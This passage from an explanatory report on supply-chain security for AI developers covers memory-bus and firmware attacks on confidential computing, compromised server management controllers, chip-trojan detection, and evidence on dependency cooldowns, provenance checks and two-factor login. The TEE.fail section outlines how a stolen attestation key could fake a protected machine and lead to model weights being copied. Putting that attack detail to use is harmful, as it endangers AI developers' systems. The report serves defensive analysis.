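| Attack | Processors affected | Equipment | Access needed | Manufacturers' response |
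|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Server motherboard | Out of scope, no fix planned for the affected chips |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel Xeon 4th and 5th generation and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Memory slot, plus control of the operating system | Out of scope, no fix planned |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | Full control of the host's software and stored firmware | AMD's expert saw no need for action |

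TEE.fail also undermined GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. With the stolen Intel key, the researchers could make a fake protected machine appear genuine and present a real NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's check while running AI workloads with no protection. They demonstrated this on dstack, a software kit for running applications in confidential machines, and did not test the large cloud providers. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

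The stolen key is a greater concern for an AI developer than someone reading its weights from memory. An attacker who has it might get the developer's own system to send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, and then copy the weights. This gives some support to the critic in the dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts, who argued that a competent team with physical access could steal a model. But the researchers did not extract a large model or attack Amazon's Nitro system.

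Of the two, Battering RAM seems better suited to a supply-chain attack. SecurityWeek reports that its interposer can stay inactive on a memory module to avoid detection. Someone who handles the server in transit could in principle install one, but they would still need a way to use it later.

### How the manufacturers replied

AMD declined to provide fixes in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because its product does not claim to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel did offer partial help against Battering RAM, saying that a memory integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against such attacks.

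The manufacturers had excluded these attacks in advance, as they say, but customers often buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust whoever runs the server, who usually has physical access to it. The difficulty of fixing the problem probably explains part of the response too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates against another attack that requires physical access, even though AMD considers that attack out of scope too. No such update is available for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said it could not change the memory encryption of existing chips through an update. An earlier Intel design for PCs used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, and servers need as much as a terabyte.

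The alternative is to check who controls the machine. Sakurai, who works for a Japanese confidential-computing company, proposes that a data-centre operator sign a certificate for the unique identifier in each of its processors. A developer would then accept a server only if the identifier in its attestation report matched a certificate from an operator the developer trusts. An attacker could no longer get a server accepted with just a key stolen from a machine outside those operators' control. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips.

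The certificate works only if the operator's machines were clean when it signed. Sakurai explicitly excludes hardware compromised in the supply chain and makes the operator responsible for its "procurement channels". A rule such as OpenAI's about buying from vetted sources would therefore still matter in a data centre where every server passes attestation.

### A root secret extracted by software

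The attack that Shen and Qin published in May 2026 needs no interposer and affects EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. AMD designed these processors so that a break-in through old firmware would not expose the keys of newer firmware. The chip derives a separate key for each firmware version from a root secret through a series of one-way calculations.

The researchers first exploited a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code to run their own program on the security processor. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses holding the root secret against reading but not properly against writing, and used this weakness to recover the secret. With it, they could forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released when it made the chip.

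AMD replied that its internal expert did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier one that uses a flaw disclosed in 2021. This is a weak reason to dismiss the finding, because nobody can repair start-up code fixed in silicon, and an attacker who controls the host can load old firmware. The damage is limited, since each chip has its own secret and Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. A developer could refuse to send weights to Milan servers.

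They also describe a risk for customers who do not use SEV-SNP. A malicious reseller could plant code in the firmware of a Milan server, and the server would still start normally. AMD's remedy is to overwrite the stored firmware with an official copy, which a buyer could do when the server arrives. The buyer would need to do something similar for the network cards in the earlier example, using firmware from the cards' maker.

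### Flaws in management controllers

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the machine, reinstall software and update firmware. It works even when the main processor is off. Shen and Qin used one to load firmware in their experiments, and an attacker who takes one over can do the same.

Attackers have exploited these controllers outside the laboratory. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malicious firmware in the controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. The malware wiped the servers' disks and blocked firmware updates while making the updates appear to have succeeded. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let attackers get in without a valid login through AMI's controller software, which many server makers use. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw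 to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA did not name the victims, and the listing does not show how widely the flaw was exploited.

The evidence on Supermicro's controllers is weaker. In September 2025 Binarly, a firmware security company, reported two ways to get a malicious update past the signature check, one of which bypassed an earlier fix. An attacker first needs administrator access to the controller. Supermicro said it knew of no malicious use.

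Confidential computing should limit what a compromised controller can read, because the design treats the board firmware as hostile. It does not stop the controller from switching off the server or wiping its disks.

### The disputed report on Supermicro boards

The best-known claim that spies tampered with servers during manufacture has never been confirmed. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese operatives had put tiny chips on Supermicro server boards at subcontractors' factories. According to the article, which relied on anonymous sources, the boards reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple.

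Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Amazon and Apple. An outside firm hired by Supermicro examined samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

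An attack of this kind is technically possible. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a small chip into a Cisco firewall, using about $200 of equipment, and gave himself remote access to it. His demonstration isn't evidence that anyone tampered with Supermicro's boards. The companies had commercial reasons to deny the story, but researchers with access to the same boards have paid attention to it for seven years and would probably have found an example if tampering had been widespread. They could still have missed a few altered boards.

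### Detecting an altered chip

An inspector can find an extra chip on a circuit board relatively easily by comparing photographs or X-rays of the board with those of a trusted one, but a change inside a processor is much harder to see.

The most direct method is to open the chip, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team made 40 small changes to the design files of four real chips, and another found 37 of the changes by comparing the files with images of the chips. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres, and those on current accelerators are much smaller. The comparison also raised about 500 false alarms among some 1.5 million circuit cells, and someone would have to examine each one by hand.

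Opening a chip to check it against its design usually destroys it, and the buyer needs the design files, which chip makers guard closely. Doing this at the scale of a data centre is still a research problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, lists matching a scanned chip to its design among the open challenges.

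A laboratory can look for hidden circuitry without destroying every chip by comparing chips with ones it trusts. It measures the power use of several chips as they run the same program, opens a few to confirm that they are clean, and looks for others whose power use differs. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal et al., 2007) reports detecting additions a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the main circuit, but the tests were simulations of chips much simpler than a modern GPU. If the supplier built the same backdoor into every unit, the trusted chips would have it too, and the laboratory might find nothing unusual.

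Baker and colleagues also consider monitoring chips from outside. Devices could copy the data that accelerators exchange, or sensors could record their power use, and an inspector could compare the results with the work the operator has declared. They propose this so that countries can check compliance with AI agreements, but a developer might use it to notice a chip doing unexpected work. Some of these devices could be fitted to existing data centres, which is useful because built-in checks are only as trustworthy as the chip's supplier. In their working paper, which draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, they expect that both built-in and external checks could be evaded until the technology improves substantially.

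### How many servers to inspect

Because thorough inspection is expensive, a buyer would normally test a sample. Suppose 1 server in 1,000 in a large fleet is altered, and the buyer picks 500 at random and inspects them perfectly. Each inspected server has a 99.9 percent chance of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one altered server is:

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 percent

The buyer would therefore miss the tampering about 60 percent of the time, and would need nearly 3,000 inspections for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If inspecting a server destroys it, even 500 inspections could easily cost more than $100 million, since a server with eight leading GPUs sells for several hundred thousand dollars.

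Inspection errors make the result worse. If the inspection catches nine in ten altered servers, the chance of detection falls to 36 percent. If it also raises a false alarm for 1 clean server in 100, the buyer can expect an average of about five false alarms and less than half a real one. Because most alarms would be false, the buyer would need a second, more reliable test.

An intelligence service may also need only one altered server. If one server in a fleet of 10,000 is altered, perfect inspections of 500 randomly chosen servers would find it 5 percent of the time. Random sampling is so much better suited to finding a bad batch of components than a targeted attack. To detect a targeted attack, a developer would do better to run cheap checks such as attestation and firmware comparison on every server, and reserve microscopic inspection for machines that behave oddly or arrive with gaps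 in their chain of custody.

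## Studies of whether supply-chain controls reduce incidents

No published study seems to have tested whether the supply-chain measures in safety frameworks reduce incidents at AI developers. Comparisons of the frameworks, such as the one by Stelling and colleagues, grade what companies have written. Testing the measures would require knowing when each developer adopted each control and how many attacks it suffered, but developers rarely publish either.

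The most relevant evidence comes from open-source software and ordinary business accounts. Package registries keep public records of millions of releases, so researchers can compare far more projects than there are AI developers. Researchers have no comparable public records for servers and accelerators.

### Security practices and reported flaws

Scorecard, a tool from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), examines a project's code repository. It scores the project from 0 to 10 on each of up to 18 practices, such as reviewing code changes, signing releases and fixing known vulnerabilities, and combines these scores into a weighted average. If the practices work, projects with higher scores should have fewer flaws.

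Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, found the opposite. Across 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages, each extra point on a package's overall security-practice score was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. The score explained only about 4 percent of the variation in vulnerability counts, and their best model of the individual practices explained 12 percent. They suspect that popularity is partly responsible, because more people test and attack a widely used package. The sample also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it left out any project that good practices had kept free of flaws.

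*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) used a much larger sample of 146,951 JavaScript packages, including packages without known vulnerabilities, and controlled for each project's age, size, downloads, contributions and number of direct dependencies. This time, higher scores were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities. The paper reports a fall of 1.4 vulnerabilities per point, but in the kind of model it used, a coefficient of −1.4 would normally mean a fall of about 75 percent. When packages that scored above the median were matched with similar packages below it, the difference was 1.9 vulnerabilities. Packages had an average of 16.4 vulnerabilities, but half had no more than one.

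This result may be partly circular. As Zahan and Williams describe it, the overall score they use to predict unfixed vulnerabilities already includes a check for them. Under Scorecard's published weights, if a package had results for only the ten checks that worked on nearly every repository, going from no open vulnerabilities to ten would lower its overall score by about 1.3 points, even if its developers' practices stayed the same.

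The results for individual practices are also hard to interpret as cause and effect. In the matched comparison, projects with a software licence had fewer vulnerabilities, and projects that reviewed code had more. A licence cannot prevent programming mistakes, so it is more likely that careful maintainers tend to add licences and that the matching did not fully account for how careful they are. Code review was more common in projects with many contributors, which may have more flaws for other reasons.

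Packages with higher scores replaced vulnerable dependencies sooner in the regression, but took about 75 days longer to do so in the matched comparison. Only about 22,000 packages had the necessary data.

Both studies mainly count honest mistakes, so they provide little evidence about whether the practices keep out planted code. They also could not assess release signing, the practice closest to provenance. In the larger study, Scorecard's signing check was inconclusive for 98 percent of repositories.

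### Matching framework tasks to known attacks

In *Closing the Chain*, Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025) started from attacks instead of flaws, reading 106 reports on three major cases. In SolarWinds, attackers altered a company's build process. In Log4j, they exploited an accidental flaw. In XZ Utils, someone spent years gaining a maintainer's trust and then added a backdoor. The researchers identified 114 attack techniques and matched them to 73 security tasks from ten frameworks. They generally kept a match only when at least three of four methods agreed, one of which used a language model.

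They then calculated what share of the tasks relevant to each attack a framework contains. The table shows the results for three documents that AI developers or RAND cite.

| Framework | SolarWinds | Log4j | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-161 | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| NIST SP 800-218 | 51% | 53% | 59% |
| SLSA | 8% | 9% | 7% |

The SLSA figure for SolarWinds works out to three of 37 tasks. This is partly because SLSA concerns how software is built and does not try to cover access rights or network monitoring. The figure is still a reason not to treat an SLSA level as a measure of a developer's whole supply chain.

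All ten frameworks lacked three relevant tasks: supporting the open-source projects an organisation relies on, scanning each working environment for malicious behaviour, and arranging in advance to share information during an attack. Limiting access by role, monitoring systems and controlling network boundaries matched the most techniques, and all three are general security measures. This fits the incidents at AI developers, where the damage often depended on what a stolen account or an infected laptop could reach.

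Hamer and colleagues did not compare companies that carried out these tasks with companies that did not, and they leave the tasks' effectiveness to future research. Their percentages also count each task equally, although one task done well may stop an attack that ten others would miss.

### Waiting before installing a new version

The evidence is stronger for a waiting period before installing new package versions, a control OpenAI was still rolling out when malicious TanStack packages reached it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed twelve attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used a stolen account or publishing token to release malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. William Woodruff, who popularised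 the idea, had earlier examined ten attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

These studies test a waiting period for new releases using past attacks, not data from companies that adopted one. The results are persuasive because the mechanism is simple. Someone who waits a day cannot install a package that the registry removed after three hours. However, the sample includes only discovered attacks, so it omits any malicious release that nobody has noticed, which would have outlasted any wait. A week can also be too short. The XZ Utils backdoor was in a February 2024 release, and a Microsoft developer found it the following month.

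Attackers can adapt too. *ConfuGuard* (2025) examined 240 malicious packages with names that imitate other packages. In 32 of them, attackers added the malware at least five days after first publishing the package. A waiting period that restarts with each version would still apply to the infected version, but a rule based on the package's age might not. Attackers could also write malware that stays inactive for the first week, like the SolarWinds malware, which stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation.

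The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait before installing new releases rely on others to find the malware, and that nobody would be safer if everyone waited for the first victims to complain. This objection is weaker where registries and security companies scan packages themselves, but their scanners perform inconsistently. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports that one tool's detection rate varied by 68 percentage points between periods. The detection rate of another tool, GuardDog, recovered to 91 percent after its developers updated its rules.

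Finding malware may also not be enough to stop its distribution. Programmers who use the language Go usually download code through a proxy that keeps copies. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that this proxy can continue to serve malicious code after the original project has disappeared from GitHub.

The blogger insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, doubts that waiting is effective and points out that it delays bug fixes and security patches. The replays count the attacks that waiting would have stopped, but not those that might have succeeded because a patch arrived late.

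Use of waiting periods for dependency updates is growing faster than the evidence on their effects. GitHub added a waiting period to Dependabot, its tool for updating dependencies, in July 2025. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted it by the end of April 2026, most often with a seven-day delay, and they describe the effects of this adoption as unknown. GitHub has since made a wait of at least three days the default, as the blogger Willison (2026) noted.

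### Checking provenance and fixing versions

Santos-Grueiro also tested a provenance rule on the same attacks. The rule, an option in the JavaScript package installer pnpm, rejects a release if its provenance record is weaker than an earlier release's. It flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious versions, because the others came from packages with no earlier provenance records to compare. With the access they had, the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding provenance records of their own.

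The rule also blocked legitimate software. With one version of pnpm, it stopped the installation of 1.6 percent of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6 percent of a sample of recently updated ones. A single security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages.

Waiting therefore did much better in this comparison, but the provenance rule flagged all five malicious versions that would have outlasted a one-day wait, so the two controls together would have stopped all 41. This combined result depends on only two incidents, and for both Santos-Grueiro had to infer that the malicious versions lacked provenance records.

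Another common recommendation is to pin dependencies by requiring an exact version of each, so that a new malicious release is not installed automatically. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated how the dependencies of many JavaScript projects would have changed over a year, with and without pinning. In projects with at least 498 dependencies, pinning only the direct ones increased exposure to malicious updates. About a quarter of the GitHub projects in the study were that large.

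They attribute this to how npm, the standard JavaScript package manager, resolves versions. Where possible, npm shares one copy of a package among everything that needs it. An exact version requirement can make sharing impossible, so npm installs another copy with its own dependencies, which may still update automatically. A lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency, prevents this for a finished application until someone regenerates the file.

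Coordinated pinning looks more promising. In a simulation of the whole npm network, pinning dependencies in 100 carefully chosen packages reduced the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30 percent. An AI developer cannot arrange this alone, though it could help pay for it. As with the waiting period, the figures measure simulated exposure rather than actual break-ins.

### Two-factor login at package registries

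PyPI, the Python package index, says it has required two-factor login since January 2024. This should make a good test of whether such a rule reduces account takeovers, because it applied to all maintainers, not just careful ones. But no study seems to have compared takeovers before and after a registry introduced one.

A simple count of incidents would be misleading, because attacks were increasing at the same time. Hamer and colleagues cite industry figures in which the number of malicious open-source packages detected each year rose from 929 in 2020 to 459,070 in 2024. Even if two-factor login prevented thousands of takeovers during those years, a count could still make it appear to have increased incidents.

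*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) provides the best large estimate, which is for business accounts. It estimates that attackers compromised 0.0079 percent of accounts with a second factor and 1.0071 percent of those without one, a 99.2 percent lower rate. People who turn on a second factor may also choose better passwords, which would explain some of the difference, but an effect this large would probably remain after accounting for a fair amount of such bias.

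It does not apply directly to package registries. In six of Santos-Grueiro's twelve incidents, the attacker held only a publishing token, which lets a program upload a package without anyone logging in. In 2024, attackers used an unrevoked publishing token to upload two malicious versions of the Python package ultralytics.

People can also give away a one-time code. In July 2025, attackers copied PyPI's website at an address that differed by one letter and passed the stolen logins to the real site. PyPI later found that they had taken over four accounts and created two tokens (PyPI, 2025). It has since added an email check for people who log in with one-time codes, and more than 52 percent of its active users now have a second factor that resists phishing (PyPI, 2025). The type of second factor an AI developer uses and how it controls tokens therefore matter as much as whether it requires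 two-factor login at all.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

In almost any study of whether supply-chain controls reduce incidents, well-run organisations can seem less secure than careless ones because they look harder for incidents and report more of them.

Companies also adopt controls in response to attacks. LiteLLM's maintainers, for example, started publishing signed build records after attackers released malicious versions of the software. A study that recorded only whether a project had ever been attacked and whether it now signs its builds would count LiteLLM as evidence that signing is associated with attacks. Researchers can avoid this mistake if they know when a developer adopted each control, but developers seldom publish those dates.

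Finally, organizations tend to adopt several controls at once. After its first compromise in 2026, OpenAI introduced a waiting period, provenance checks and better protection of credentials at about the same time. If its incidents had then stopped, nobody outside the company could have told which measure had worked. The Scorecard data have the same problem on a larger scale, because projects that review code also tend to be well maintained.

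A larger sample does not solve any of these problems. Zahan and Williams had repair times for about 22,000 packages and still got opposite answers from two reasonable methods.

### How many developer-years a study would need

Research on AI developers has the additional problem of very small numbers. Suppose eight developers operate for three years and none discovers tampered hardware. That makes 24 developer-years without an incident. A common rule for such cases divides three by the number of observations to get an upper bound with 95 percent confidence:

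3 ÷ 24 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent a year

The rule works because, at a rate of 12.5 percent, 24 developer-years would produce three incidents on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 percent. The absence of incidents is therefore compatible with an average of one incident a year among the eight developers. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 300 developer-years without an incident, or more than 37 years for this group.

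This calculation assumes that developers discover all tampering. If they discover only half, the bound doubles to 25 percent. It also treats the developers as independent, although several may buy servers from the same manufacturer.

To find out whether a control works is much harder still. Suppose 10 percent of developers without a hardware check suffer an incident each year, and the check reduces this to 5 percent. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of developer-years needed in each group is approximately:

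7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The part in brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the researcher wants to detect. With four developers in each group, the study would take about 108 years. With all twelve companies that METR counted, six in each group, it would take about 72. Detecting the effect of a control that cut incidents from 10 percent to 1 percent would take roughly 97 developer-years per group, or about 24 years with eight developers.

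A study could therefore easily find no significant difference between developers with and without a hardware check even if the check halved the risk. Such a result would not be evidence that the check is useless.

### Data that could answer the question

Researchers could learn much more from events that happen often, such as blocked package installations. Suppose 20 percent of attempts to install a malicious package succeed on laptops without a new setting, and 10 percent succeed on laptops with it. By the same formula, a researcher would need only about 200 attempts in each group to detect this difference. A developer with thousands of laptops and automated builds might record that many within months. The attempts should come from several different attacks, because 200 attempts to install the same package mostly repeat one observation.

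A staggered roll-out would make the comparison fairer. Large companies rarely update every device on the same day, so the security team could randomly choose which ordinary laptops get the setting first. That way, the early group would not simply be the most careful staff. Devices with access to model weights could still go first, outside the experiment. Introducing the controls on different dates would also help separate their effects.

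Changes to default settings allow an easier but less exact test. When GitHub made Dependabot wait three days by default before proposing a new release, the change affected many projects whose maintainers had never considered the issue. Researchers could compare how often Dependabot proposed malicious versions before and after the change, and account for the general rise in attacks by making the same comparison for an update tool whose settings stayed the same.

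Near-misses would add information about rarer threats. Examples include a server that fails attestation, a supplier's stolen login that the developer catches in time, or a delivery with a broken chain of custody. Developers would have to use the same definition of a near-miss and report how many servers, logins and deliveries they checked, because otherwise the most watchful company would again look the worst.

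For hardware, simulated attacks are probably the quickest source of data. A developer's red team could put ten altered network cards into normal deliveries without telling the inspectors. If the inspectors missed all ten, the developer could be 95 percent confident that its checks catch fewer than about 26 percent of such cards. That result would be far more useful than 24 developer-years without a known incident, but it would apply only to the kinds of tampering the red team can imitate. An intelligence service may be able to tamper more skillfully.

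Insurers could also link controls to losses across many companies, because they often ask customers which controls they use and later see which customers file claims. These data are commercial, and an insurer that also sells security services has an interest in the result. Customers may overstate their controls to get a lower premium, and an insurer may never hear of losses too small for a claim. The theft of research and model weights, which concerns AI developers most, may not lead to a claim.
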